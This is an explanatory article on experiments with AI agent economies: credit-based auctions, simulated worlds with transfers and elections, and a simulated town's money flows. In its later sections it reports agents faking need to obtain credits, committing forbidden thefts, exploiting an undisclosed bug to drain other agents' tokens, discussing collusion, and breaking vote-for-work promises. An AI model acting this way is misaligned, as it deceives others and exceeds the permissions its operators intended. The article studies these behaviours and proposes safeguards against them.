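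Every few tasks, each agent also pays the same rent, and the software deletes any agent that can't afford it. The software then adds new agents in two ways. It can give a new agent a slightly changed copy of the richest agent's prompt, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation. Or it can start from the prompt of a bankrupt or very poor agent and try to correct what went wrong, which they call exploration.

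New agents need starting wealth. In the Hayek machine, the parent paid this out of its own balance, so it had to be well off before it could reproduce, and it received a share of the child's profits. In the published procedure for Economy of Minds, the parent contributes nothing, so the system creates the new agent's money.

Newcomers' starting balances look like the kind of outside funding that ruined the Hayek machine. A newcomer that bids more than its work is worth gradually passes its starting balance to whichever agent acts before it. Restoring the balances after a bankruptcy cancels only the payments from the final task. The problem may never show up in 30 tasks, but a much longer run could favour agents that get their income from newcomers that overbid.

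### What rent does to idle wealth

Without rent, an agent that never offered to act would never lose credits, and the population would fill up with unneeded agents. Rent limits how long an idle agent can last. At 1 credit per task, an idle agent with 5 credits lasts five tasks and one with 50 lasts fifty.

A holding cap of 20 credits would take 30 of the richer agent's 50 credits and none of the poorer agent's 5. Rent takes 1 credit from each, which is 2% of the richer agent's balance and 20% of the poorer agent's, so the poorer agent goes bankrupt first. Demurrage would take the same percentage of both balances and bankrupt neither agent.

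Rent is a weak defence against hoarding. An agent that earns 6 credits a task and pays 1 in rent can accumulate credits for as long as it keeps winning. Rent is used here to remove agents that earn too little to cover it. This keeps the population small, which is necessary with language models because each one must be run at every step.

Rent can also remove useful agents. At a rent of 1, the search agent and the reader in the example would just break even, and at 1.5 they would slowly go broke, although no task could succeed without them. A specialist needed in one task out of twenty has to earn 20 credits in that task to cover a rent of 1 for all twenty. In a credit economy with a flat membership charge, rarely needed skills would probably disappear before common ones.

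The Hayek machine charged agents for the instructions they executed, so wasteful agents paid more. Economy of Minds charges the same rent whether an agent writes fifty words or five hundred. An agent's wealth therefore doesn't reflect its running cost.

### Five tasks

Qi and colleagues deliberately made their agents weak. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, each agent had one role (planning, carrying out a step or checking it) and could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time. In the financial research test, each agent had one of four tools. They compared groups of these agents with "complete" agents that could use everything.

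The science questions come from the research part of the FrontierScience benchmark. In accelerator design, agents arrange calculations on a chip to reduce its energy use multiplied by its running time. In Cloudcast, they edit a program that sends data between cloud regions as cheaply as possible. Lower figures are better on the last two tasks.

| Task | Economy, mean | Economy, best | Complete agent |
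|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% mean, 5.0% best |
| Accelerator design | 39.3 (over 24 designs) | | 43.1 |
| Cloudcast | $673 | $657 | $930 |

Qi and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on MATH rose from 15.9 per cent before training to 57.0 per cent after it, but the second figure comes from the best run. The mean was 43.9 per cent, eight points below the model's officially reported score, which is the figure for a single complete agent. With another small model, Gemma-2-9B, accuracy rose from 4.2 to 45.1 per cent, compared with 44.3 per cent for the complete agent. The 45.1 is presumably from a best run too, in which case the average group did worse than a single complete agent with either model.

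In finance, the economy's mean score is higher than those of all three systems it was compared with. The complete agent in the table, which uses a standard method called ReAct, scored 45 per cent. A self-improving agent called GEA and a group of agents that debated their answers each scored 50 per cent. But the test had only 20 questions, so each question is worth five points and the economy's average lead over GEA is half a question. On the science test, which also had 20 questions, the economy got four right and GEA got one, but these are each system's best scores from several recorded during training.

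The two engineering results are stronger. In chip design, the economy beat both the complete agent and DOSA, a specialised search method that scored 80.2. On the hardest of the 24 designs, its result was 37.5 times better than DOSA's, though on at least one other it was less than half as good. On Cloudcast, the economy's cost averaged $673 over three attempts, according to the *Economy of Minds* website. Even that average is well below the $930 of OpenEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites a program. The economy took 30 rounds, compared with OpenEvolve's 300.

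However, a round in the economy can use a lot of computing time. In one science task with 12 agents and ten steps, the language model may have had to make up to 120 decisions about whether to act, in addition to the ten actions. John (2026) writes in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, that the team still plans to compare a group of agents with a single model on equal computing budgets. Until it does, extra computing time remains a possible explanation for part of the advantage.

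### Which parts of the economy matter

Qi and colleagues changed the rent and the rewards on MATH, and removed whole parts of the system in finance.

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, original | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| Rent multiplied by 10 | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| Rewards cut to a fifth | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Rewards multiplied by 4 | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Finance, original | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
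| No exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Multiplying the rent by ten lowered the mean by only two points, so average performance doesn't seem very sensitive to it. Raising or lowering the rewards had a slightly larger effect, and the three-agent example suggests why. With a reward of 2 instead of 10, the answerer loses credits even when it is right. With a reward of 40, one success pays for nine failures, so bankruptcy removes hardly any agents.

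In the finance test, removing the auction lowered the score by 4.5 points, which is less than one question. Removing exploration lowered it by 26.5 points, and removing exploitation by 19. Most of the benefit in that test came from rewriting prompts in response to successes and failures, and much less came from letting bids decide which agent acts. An operator could probably get a good part of the benefit without a market by recording which agents took part in successful tasks and revising the others. The wealth figures provide such a record, though other records might work as well.

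The revised prompts look better. In the science run, the agent that did calculations began with four general instructions. Five generations later, it had eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the result back into the original problem. Some tasks then took fewer steps because this agent no longer needed another agent to check its work.

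On Cloudcast, the agent that requested scores learned to run cheap checks first. Its predecessors had wasted scoring requests on programs that hadn't improved.

### Usefulness or luck

The software copies the richest agent on the assumption that wealth shows which agents are useful. The Hayek machine trained on hundreds of thousands of puzzles, enough for good and bad luck to largely cancel out, but they may not cancel out over only 30 tasks.

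An answerer that bids 4, starts with 10 credits and is right half the time gains 1 credit per task on average, so it deserves to survive. If we ignore rent and repeated tasks, it still has a 40 per cent chance of going broke at some point, because a few early failures are enough. Doubling its starting balance reduces the chance to 18 per cent.

An answerer that is right only 30 per cent of the time loses 1 credit per task on average. About one in 37 such agents will get their first three tasks right and hold 28 credits. At the average rate of loss, an agent with 28 credits would last another 28 tasks, nearly all of the finance training run. If it is the richest agent during that time, the software will copy it.

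An agent can also stay rich after it stops being useful. When the software copies the richest agent, the copy enters with a higher bid and wins whenever both compete to act. The original then earns nothing, and only rent reduces its balance. It may remain the richest agent for many tasks, so the software may keep copying it after a better version has taken its work.

Wealth was a poor guide in one case from the chip-design runs. On one design, two descendants of the agents that summarise earlier attempts quickly lost their starting wealth and went bankrupt. On another, a planning agent had two successful offspring, and its family kept winning auctions.

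In the science run, descendants of a single calculating agent took part in nine of the eleven successful training tasks. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that agents that contribute accumulate wealth. But every successful sequence they list includes a calculating agent, so whichever family held that role would have collected the credit. A family with an early lead also produces more descendants, which gives it more chances to take part in later successes.

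The order of the tasks also matters. When Qi and colleagues trained the agents on easy mathematics problems first, accuracy reached about 57 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent when the hard ones came first. They explain this by the agents learning simple routines before difficult ones. The agents' balances could also have contributed, since early failures bankrupt agents that might have done well later, while early successes give agents a reserve. To test directly whether wealth measures an agent's contribution, researchers could remove the richest agent after training, then a poor one, and compare how far accuracy falls.

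In a finance run, Qi and colleagues added a generalist agent with all four tools to see whether it would take over. The number of generalists rose briefly around the eleventh task and then fell back to one, while the specialists in searching company filings and those in searching the web grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's prompt had filled up with advice for every situation, while the specialists' prompts had become more exact about their own tools.

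### How little the agents decide

Agents estimate how well suited they are to a step, but the estimate only determines whether they enter the auction. The software sets the bid, although John writes that agents bid according to their estimate, and the payment is automatic. Agents earn and hold credits, and credits move between them, but no agent can choose to pay another, refuse a payment or buy anything.

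The agents may not be told that they have money. The prompts that Qi and colleagues reproduce for the calculating agent, the scoring agent and the generalist don't mention wealth, bids or rent. An agent without this information acts the same whether it is rich or poor. It can't save for a hard task, or become cautious when it is nearly broke and the software is about to delete it.

The economy stops when training ends, so testing involves no payments, rewards, rent, births or bankruptcies, and the frozen bids serve only to rank the agents that want to act. All the test scores above come from agents in this state. Wealth in Economy of Minds is a running score used during training to determine which prompts survive. The results provide no evidence about how agents behave when they can decide what to buy.

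In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, agents come a little closer to making such decisions. Each agent buys the unfinished task from the previous one, works on it and sells it on, and its profit accounts for the cost of its model use. A small neural network attached to the agent learns what the task is worth to the agent and how far below that value to bid. The language model itself still doesn't set prices, partly because such models are bad at judging their own costs and chances of success.

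Once agents can adjust their bids, their profits depend on competition. If several identical answerers compete for a task worth 10, they bid the price up to 10 and none makes a profit. If there is only one, it can offer almost nothing, so the reader in the earlier example would pay 3, receive perhaps 0.1 and soon go broke. Gemp and colleagues observed this collapse in an experiment with no competition. Where agents had similar skills but different costs and strengths, they made a profit and the group solved more tasks than centrally managed systems.

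Fixed payments also protect Economy of Minds against collusion. Together, the three agents in the example gain 8 credits when they solve a task and lose 2 when they fail, so the group breaks even at a success rate of 20 per cent. The answerer alone needs 40 per cent to break even. If the other two could give it some of their profits, the group could keep an answerer that fails seven times in ten and still gain credits. Qi and colleagues show that bankruptcy is sure to eliminate a colluding group only if every part of the group that might survive loses credits in its dealings with outsiders. Their agents cannot share profits this way, but agents that choose their own transfers can.

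## What agents do when they can transfer credits: 24 simulated worlds

In Economy of Minds the software makes every payment, so agents can't lend, share profits or buy favours. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) left those choices to the agents. They built 24 small simulated worlds in which agents could earn credits, hold them and send them to one another. They didn't tell the agents whether to trade, help others or keep promises.

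### The rules of a world

Each world starts with six identical agents, running on either GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasts up to 25 days. Every agent begins with 38 credits, called "energy", and loses 3 a day plus 0.08 each time it calls its language model. An agent whose balance reaches zero drops out for good.

Three jobs are available each day, paying 14, 22 and 34 units. Each is a puzzle from Google's hacking contests, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. A program checks the flag, so an agent can't get paid for a wrong answer that looks right. Solved puzzles are the only source of new energy.

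An agent's next balance is its current balance, minus the charges for model calls and for the day, plus its pay for accepted jobs, plus whatever others sent it, minus whatever it sent them. In symbols,

$$B_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\;B_t-0.08\,n_t-3+P_t+G_t-S_t\big)$$

$B_t$ is the agent's balance on day $t$, and $n_t$ is the number of model calls it makes. $P_t$ is its pay for assigned jobs that the checker accepted, $G_t$ is the energy that others gave it, and $S_t$ is the energy it sent. Taking the maximum with 0 means a balance can't fall below zero.

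Suppose an agent has 10 units, makes 25 calls, solves the cheapest puzzle and gives 1.5 units to another agent. It ends the day with 10 − 2 − 3 + 14 − 1.5 = 17.5 units.

### Gifts and loans

Zhang and Shang first ran one world without jobs. The agents still had balances, daily charges, elections, a renewable public supply and a way to send each other energy. They exchanged 83 messages but never sent each other energy. Their elected leaders chose how much to take from the public supply on eight occasions, and took the largest amount on seven of them.

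All six agents in that world dropped out because they hit a separate limit on model calls. Each still had energy to give at the end, as Zhang and Shang point out. But no agent was short of energy, so a gift of it couldn't have kept anyone going. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of paid work from the effect of shortage.

In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers totalling 135 units, although two of the worlds had none. The average transfer was 1.6 units, about half the daily charge. Thirty-four transfers went to an agent that couldn't meet its next daily charge. Of these, 32 raised the recipient's balance above the charge, and 30 recipients were still active after paying it.

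Some of the other transfers were loans. Zhang and Shang count a transfer as a loan when the agents discuss a debt and a payment in the opposite direction follows within a day, and they found 18 in the main worlds. This definition excludes unpaid loans, so the count doesn't measure how often borrowers default.

Whether agents help each other may depend on the goal that the operator sets. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) put five small language models in a similar economy, where agents earned energy by answering multiple-choice questions and spent it on every word fragment they generated. Larger models spent more per fragment. The agents made no donations in five runs of 30 rounds when told to maximise their own energy, but when they were told to maximise the group's total, one agent spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations.

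Those donations were mostly a bad investment. The two largest models received 59 of them over the five runs, but earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they spent. Two smaller agents that never ran out under the individual goal sometimes ran out under the shared one, partly because they gave so much away. As in the hacking worlds, agents gave mainly to keep others running. When Hansen and colleagues charged every model the same price per fragment, no agent ran out and none donated, even under the shared goal.

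When agents give credits to those in need, others have a reason to fake need. In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ten agents lived in each of five simulated towns for up to 15 days and needed credits to keep running. Some agents told one neighbour after another that they had no credits and would shut down, when the ledger showed they had credits left. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false pleas in the town that ran on Claude, seven in a town of mixed models, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. These figures come from one representative run of each town. The Claude town had no thefts, assaults or arson, so a count of forbidden actions alone would have made it look honest.

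An operator can block this particular lie by showing the sender the recipient's balance before a transfer goes through.

### Work covered a quarter of the costs

The totals for the 12 main worlds make it possible to compare what agents earned with what they owed. The agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. They were active for 791 agent-days, counting one agent for one day as one, and made 18,349 model calls. Their charges were therefore

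$$791\times 3+18{,}349\times 0.08\approx 2{,}373+1{,}468=3{,}841$$

Earnings from work covered about 25 per cent of the charges, and the starting balances, which totalled 2,736 units, covered nearly all the rest. The two sources together fall about 160 units short, presumably because an agent's final charge often exceeded its remaining balance.

The average agent cost 4.86 units a day to run, so its starting balance alone would have lasted just under eight days. It lasted 11 of the 25 days. Paid work therefore added about three days per agent.

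The shortage came mostly from the agents' lack of skill. A full day's jobs paid 70 units and six agents cost about 29 units a day, so a group that solved everything would have earned more than twice what it needed. The agents earned 944 units from 62 puzzles paying 14, 22 or 34 units each, which means at least 54 were the lowest-paying kind. Solving two of those a day would nearly have kept all six agents going, but they fell short of that too.

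Gifts couldn't close this gap, because they only move energy from one agent to another. Agents also sent each other only 135 units, compared with the 3,841 they owed, so these worlds provide little evidence about whether earned money circulates. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that pays real bills, except that no experimenter provides the first 38 units.

### An elected agent that assigns the work

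The main experiment tested the effect of controlling who gets work. In six worlds, the agents elected a leader from among themselves to assign each day's puzzles. In the other six, they still campaigned and elected a leader, but the software assigned the puzzles at random. Since both groups had elections and a leader, a difference between them should come from the power to assign work.

Zhang and Shang measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. They calculated it for the jobs each agent had received so far and for current balances, then averaged the two over the life of the world. This average was 0.085 higher in worlds where the elected agent assigned work, with a difference of 0.122 in GPT worlds and 0.047 in DeepSeek worlds.

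With three worlds of each kind in each model family, there are 400 ways to attach the labels "assigns work" and "title only". Ten of them produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, which gives p = 0.025, exactly the highest value Zhang and Shang had said they would accept. The direction was the same in both families and did not change when any single world was removed, but the evidence comes from only 12 worlds.

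Inequality rose mainly in energy balances, by 0.149, compared with only 0.020 in the number of jobs. Elected agents gave themselves work more often than the random system did, and a leader that takes the right puzzle can earn more from the same number of jobs. The measure also counts an agent that has dropped out as having zero energy, so some of the difference may reflect when agents dropped out rather than how the survivors divided their income.

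Worlds with elected agents had 2.7 fewer days on which work went unassigned than worlds with random assignment. The longest stretch for which any agent went without work was also shorter, averaging 4.2 days compared with 5.7. An operator who takes the power to assign work away from the agents may get a more equal economy in which more work goes undone.

### Promises and votes

Control over work also gave candidates jobs to offer. Zhang and Shang counted a promise only if it named the candidate, the recipient, the job and the election. They counted a traded vote only if the request, the vote, the victory and the promised job appeared in the records in that order. The table includes three more groups of worlds, in which an elected agent always assigned the work. One group left out the instruction to survive, one replaced political words with neutral symbols, and one removed every effect of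 energy balances.

| Events | Assigns work (6 worlds) | Title only (6) | No survival instruction (4) | Neutral words (4) | Balances have no effect (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 52 | 34 | 46 | 47 | 1 |
| Loans | 13 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Promises of work | 10 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 36 |
| Promises kept | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Votes traded for work | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Agents made no promises of work where the winner had only a title. They seem to have understood which office was worth campaigning for.

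In one exchange, agent 5 asked agent 4 for its vote and offered it one of the three jobs, with first choice of category. Agent 5 won and gave the jobs to agents 2, 6 and 1. It later admitted to agent 4, "You were the one I cut." Of the ten promises in the main worlds, this was the only one clearly broken. Agents kept four, and the other five were neither kept nor clearly broken. For example, a promise doesn't count as broken if the candidate loses.

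Paying an office-holder also encouraged deals in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026). Groups of five agents contributed tokens to a shared project and elected a manager who could reward or punish members. When the manager had no salary, only Claude and Qwen agents privately offered favours for votes. When the manager earned five tokens a round, on top of the 20 that every agent received, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents did so too. GPT-4o agents never did. These are older models, and Seyedin and colleagues ran each set-up only five times and give no measure of variation, so the small differences between models may mean little.

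The parties honoured only 18 per cent of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward. Voters broke 39 per cent and managers 33 per cent. In *Emergence World*, agents in the Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but only two trades took place across all five towns. In one of them, the recipient publicly rejected the payment and returned it.

An operator who only reads messages would see far more vote trading than occurs. When Zhang and Shang searched their agents' messages for promises by wording alone, they found 169 candidates, of which only 54 were promises by their definition. The operator could also miss things, because a leader can leave an agent without work and never mention it in a message.

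Elections did little to discipline managers in the experiments of Seyedin and colleagues. Groups running on a single model re-elected their first manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed manager in four of 48. Challengers split the opposition vote, which let the incumbent win. A majority can also use elections against the minority. In *LLM Economist* (2025), two of three agents kept electing each other to the office that set taxes, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off.

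### When balances stop mattering

In the last four worlds in the table, agents could still earn energy, see their balances and make transfers, but running out of energy had no consequences. All 24 agents stayed active for the full 25 days. They made only 1 transfer, which did not rescue an agent, compared with 41 transfers, including 12 rescues, in the four matching worlds where energy mattered.

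The agents continued to compete for work. They held 89 contested elections and made 36 promises of work, up from 9 in the matching worlds. On half of the days when they assigned work, up from about 15 per cent, leaders gave jobs to agents that had already had more than their share. The longest time an agent went without work rose by almost four days.

Some of these increases occurred because agents that never drop out have more days on which to campaign, make promises and leave each other out. These four worlds had 600 agent-days, compared with an average of about 264 for four main worlds. The extra days could explain roughly a doubling of promises, but promises quadrupled. A longer-lasting world also doesn't by itself raise the share of assignment days that favoured agents with more past work.

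The totals also combine two different model families. The differences that Zhang and Shang report for each family imply that at least 39 of the 41 transfers in the matching worlds took place in the two GPT worlds. At least 34 of the 36 promises, and all five traded votes, came from the two DeepSeek worlds in which energy had no effect. So GPT agents stopped giving, while DeepSeek agents, which had given almost nothing to begin with, campaigned more. In both families, agents showed more favouritism towards those that already had more work.

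Zhang and Shang conclude that wording mattered much less than consequences. Transfers stayed about as common when they removed the instruction to survive or replaced the political words, but the conclusion holds less well for loans. The four matching worlds with the original wording had 12 loans, all in the two GPT worlds, and each change of wording left only one. Promises also fell from 9 to 2 with neutral words. Each comparison had only two worlds per model family, so chance could explain either result, or one group of agents may have got into the habit of lending.

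The design limits the findings in other ways. All six agents in a world had the same skills, and every job was the same kind of puzzle, so an agent had little reason to hire another. That may be why the transfers were mostly gifts and loans instead of payments for services. Each world also had only six voters, so each vote was worth a lot to a candidate. In a market with thousands of agents, a candidate would have to promise far more work to win an election, or gain control of the market another way.

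### A shared pool that agents could take from

In these worlds, the agent that owned the energy started every transfer. In September 2026, the blogger snats ran an informal experiment, described in *The agents, they just want to talk*, that unintentionally tested the opposite. Snats gave five GPT-5.6 agents a limited number of output tokens and a common pool to draw on, and told them to live as long as possible. The instructions mentioned new tasks, but the agents never received any.

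The agents had a tool for taking tokens from the pool. Because of a coding mistake, it also let them take tokens from another agent by entering that agent's name. Nobody told them this, and snats left the mistake in after seeing them use it. In one run, each agent started with 2,000 tokens and had to sign its messages in a shared file, so the others could see what name to enter. Agent 1 took 1,750 tokens from agent 3. According to snats, agents openly discussed joining forces to empty the others' balances.

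In an earlier run, the agents had long random identifiers and 5,000 tokens each. They first raced to drain the pool and later began leaving notes and cooperating. The runs differed in several ways, so it isn't clear whether names, smaller balances or something else led to the theft. The experiment also used only one kind of model, and snats gives transcripts instead of counts over many runs. It does show that these agents could find and use a permission that no one had described to them.

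Payment software should block an agent from sending credits from any account but its own, instead of relying on instructions. In the mixed town of *Emergence World*, the rules prohibited theft, but a tool for it existed and agents committed 24 thefts. Two Gemini agents committed 20 of them.

An agent with a privileged place in the queue can do a lot of damage, even where taking is legitimate. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents drew on a pool that doubled after each round, up to $120, and collapsed if they left less than $12. In the equal version, all four chose at the same time and could take up to $30 each. In two other versions, one agent chose last, after seeing what the rest had taken. A "boss" still had the $30 limit, while a "king" could take everything left.

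Across the six models in Borah's main comparison, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in 90 per cent of runs with equal agents, 47 per cent with a boss and 23 per cent with a king. When the king could also lie about the size of the pool, the figure was 13 per cent. The limit on the boss helped a good deal, but everyone in the equal version had the same limit, so much of the harm must have come from the boss's position.

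### Why a cap on balances doesn't reach this power

An agent that controls who may earn can have power over others without being rich. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, a job paying 14 units kept an average agent active for almost three days. The agent that assigned jobs could therefore decide who stayed active, even if its own balance was small. In the worlds where balances had no effect, leaders still left some agents without work for more than a week, and a cap on holdings would have changed nothing.

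A holding cap could even strengthen such a leader, because it limits the savings that protect other agents when they lose access to work. If the cap is 20 units and an agent uses 4.86 units a day, an agent at the cap that gets no work runs out on the fifth day, whereas one with 38 units lasts until the eighth. The leader is subject to the cap too, but it can give itself another job whenever it needs one.

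An earning limit would address the problem more directly, since it would stop a leader from taking the best-paid work every day. But the leader could still leave other agents out. To prevent that, an operator has to limit the leader's discretion, for instance by guaranteeing every agent a job after a certain number of days without one, or by offering work first to the qualified agent with the lowest balance. Zhang and Shang tested neither rule. Rotating the office may not be enough. In worlds where balances had no effect, the most frequent leader held office only about 30 per cent of the time, less than in the main worlds, but assignments still favoured agents that had already had more work.

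Operators should also look at general rules that could exclude someone later. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents share a fishery and vote on laws written as short programs, including laws that removed a member. In a separate test, agents voted on versions of one such law and passed it 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove at once, but 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. Showing them the full program didn't close the gap, although most could describe the removal in their own words. Voters might be more careful if a preview ran a proposed access rule against several possible futures and named the agents it would exclude in each.

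Proposals to remove a member almost disappeared when Rehm gave communities a treasury of 100 units at the start. The fishery couldn't feed all five agents, and without a treasury only one of 40 communities lasted to the end without anyone starving. With the treasury, 11 of 40 did, ten of them with all five members still present. The agents could draw on it only by passing a law to share it out, so no single agent controlled who received help.

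## Whether earned money circulates: a simulated town of 100 agents

Zhang and Shang's agents earned too little to show whether earned money circulates. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, by Sajal Regmi and two colleagues at Karela Technologies, put 100 language-model agents in a simulated copy of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, and tracked their money for up to 26 simulated weeks. These agents had steady wages and more money than they needed. When more tourists came, the money they spent reached the town's businesses but went almost no further.

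### The town and its ledger

Each agent has a wallet, a bank account and 19 possible actions, such as working a shift, buying food, paying another agent or inviting one to talk. It can see only what is within 80 metres. The town has 762 businesses, 735 of which have menus, with a total of 3,981 priced items. Some agents own a business and can set its prices and pay its wages.

Regmi and colleagues analysed 91 runs. All the agents in a run used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B in 73 runs and gpt-oss-20b in the other 18. Eighty-six were standard runs of 336 simulated hours (two weeks), four lasted 12 weeks and one lasted 26 weeks.

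Money enters and leaves the town only through two recorded accounts, one for tourists and one for the government. Every other payment adds to one balance exactly what it takes from another. If a tourist pays 500 rupees for dinner and the restaurant pays 300 of it to a waiter, the other 200 must still be in the restaurant's account. Without this rule, money could disappear through a software error, and nobody could tell the error from a fall in spending. A second program checked every run and found that the change in each agent's balance always equalled the sum of its recorded payments.

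### Twelve times as many tourists

The main experiment compares towns where one tourist arrived every two hours with towns where six arrived every hour. Amounts are in Nepalese rupees and cover two weeks.

| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist spending | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that traded | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
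| Revenue per trading business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.2 |

Revenue rose by about 1,048,000 rupees and wages by about 7,000, so workers received less than 1% of the increase. The small changes in wages and repricing could both be due to chance.

Subtracting tourist spending from revenue suggests that residents spent roughly 202,000 rupees with few tourists and 203,000 with many. Nearly all the extra revenue therefore came directly from tourists, and hardly any came from workers spending that money again at the businesses.

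Regmi and colleagues trace the break in circulation to the businesses. The whole rise in revenue came from 50% more businesses making sales and each taking in about three times as much. Neither change required owners to raise wages or prices, and they rarely tried to. Agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 actions.

The town's design explains part of this. If each owner has one business, at most 100 of the 762 businesses have an owner who could change a price. Even so, those owners changed only about 12 of the roughly 540 menu items they would control, or 2 per cent. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the starting menus make prices sticky. Two weeks is also a short time, since human employers seldom revise pay that quickly.

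They say that the gains went to owners, but inequality in the agents' own balances was the same with few tourists as with many. The money seems to have stayed in the business accounts, which are harder to interpret than the agents' wallets. Businesses held 5.1 million rupees more in the towns with many tourists, about five times the difference in revenue, so the extra money must include something besides revenue.

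### A grant that stayed in the wallet

To see what agents do with extra money that reaches them directly, Regmi and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, one day into the run. Thirteen days later, the recipients were still ahead of the other agents by 96.7 per cent of the grant. They had spent 2,096 rupees each on purchases, compared with 1,896 for the others. The difference of 200 rupees is 4 per cent of the grant and could be due to chance. Human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall, though studies usually follow people for months.

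Money circulated in the town through residents' ordinary purchases. These came to about three-quarters of their wages whether tourists were few or many, so extra income didn't change the share they spent.

The recipients also had little reason to spend more. The median agent had about 24,000 rupees, enough for more than five months of purchases at the usual rate, and a person with that reserve might save a windfall too. There may also have been little to buy. Food is the only purchase among the economic actions that Regmi and colleagues list, and a richer agent wouldn't eat much more.

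### Wealth rankings in longer runs

After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth had barely changed. Its rank correlation with the starting order was 0.964, where 1 means an unchanged order and 0 means no relation. The correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26. After two weeks, 21 per cent of agents had moved to a different fifth of the ranking, rising to 45 per cent after 12 weeks and 46 per cent after 26. Random reshuffling would move 80 per cent.

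The rankings were stable early on largely because balances were large relative to two weeks' savings. In that time the average agent earned about 2,600 rupees and spent about 2,000, adding about 600 to a typical balance of around 24,000. Over 26 weeks, its wages would total about 34,000 rupees, enough to change its rank. Rankings can therefore shift because savings have had time to add up, even if money circulates no faster. Steady saving could also explain why inequality fell in the longer runs, since adding the same amount to every balance narrows the relative gaps.

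Regmi and colleagues conclude that studies of agent societies should always state how long they ran, because a two-week study would have reported an unchanging distribution. Every 12-week run showed more movement than every two-week run. The 26-week figure comes from a single run.

### The model matters more than memory

Regmi and colleagues planned 30 runs for each condition but completed only nine, so they compared runs that shared the same random starting draws. As expected, using a second layout of agents around the town made no difference to the economy. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable economic effect either, but with only six pairs of runs, they could have missed a real one.

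Replacing Qwen with gpt-oss-20b changed everything Regmi and colleagues measured. Median wealth fell by 23 per cent, and 62 per cent more agents moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution. Failed economic actions more than doubled, so part of the change may come from clumsier tool use rather than different decisions about money. Regmi and colleagues didn't repeat the cash grant with gpt-oss, so the finding about windfalls is based on only one model.

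It may well not hold for other models. *S$^2$-MAS* (2026) describes models trained to make financial decisions for households, and tests them on a Chinese tax cut from 2018. Two of the models received an average gain of 229 yuan per household, along with advice from a standard economic calculation. The smaller model kept about 92 per cent of the gain as cash, while the larger one spent slightly more than all of it. Without the advice, and with no uncertainty about income, the smaller model raised spending by more than twice the gain, while the larger one cut its spending and saved heavily. A test of one model in one setting is therefore a poor guide even to what the same model will do in another setting.

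### Three reasons for an idle balance

An unspent balance looks the same in a ledger whatever the reason for it. An agent may be hoarding because it wants a larger balance. A business owner may have failed to revise wages or prices, so money builds up at the business instead of reaching workers. Or an agent may not have noticed a chance to spend.

The evidence is strongest for the failure to revise wages and prices, because the records show it directly. The records don't show why the owners left wages alone. Regmi and colleagues suggest, but haven't run, a test that would remind owners they can raise wages when a shift sells out, and check whether more of the revenue then reaches workers.

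There is less evidence that the agents hoarded deliberately. Agents that received the grant kept it, but an agent with ample savings and nothing to buy would do the same. Removing memory hardly changed wealth, which is slight evidence against a long-term plan to save, because an agent that couldn't remember such a plan would have had to form it again each time.

Saving may also be a habit the models learned in training. According to *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a language model's financial advice implies unusually high patience and tells people to spend less than they earn throughout their working lives. Nearly a third of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10 per cent, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a calculation. An agent that applied such a rule to its own wages would build up a balance even if it had no planned use for the money.

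The agents plausibly failed to notice chances to spend, because they also disregarded plain messages about another tool. Under Qwen, 97 per cent of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because of a limit on simultaneous conversations. In one run, agents were told 3,894 times that they were already in too many conversations, but they showed no measurable shift away from the tool. Krishnan's *Homo Agenticus*, a list of lessons from his experiments with agents, describes them as inclined to finish a job themselves instead of trading or asking for help. But it is still a guess that the town's agents overlooked useful purchases, because Regmi and colleagues don't identify any that they missed.

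An experiment could test whether agents hoard money or overlook useful purchases. The town could sell a tool that raises an agent's pay by more than the tool costs, and the experimenters could tell only half the grant recipients about it. If only the informed agents bought it, the others had overlooked it. If the informed agents understood the offer and still kept their money, hoarding would be the better explanation.

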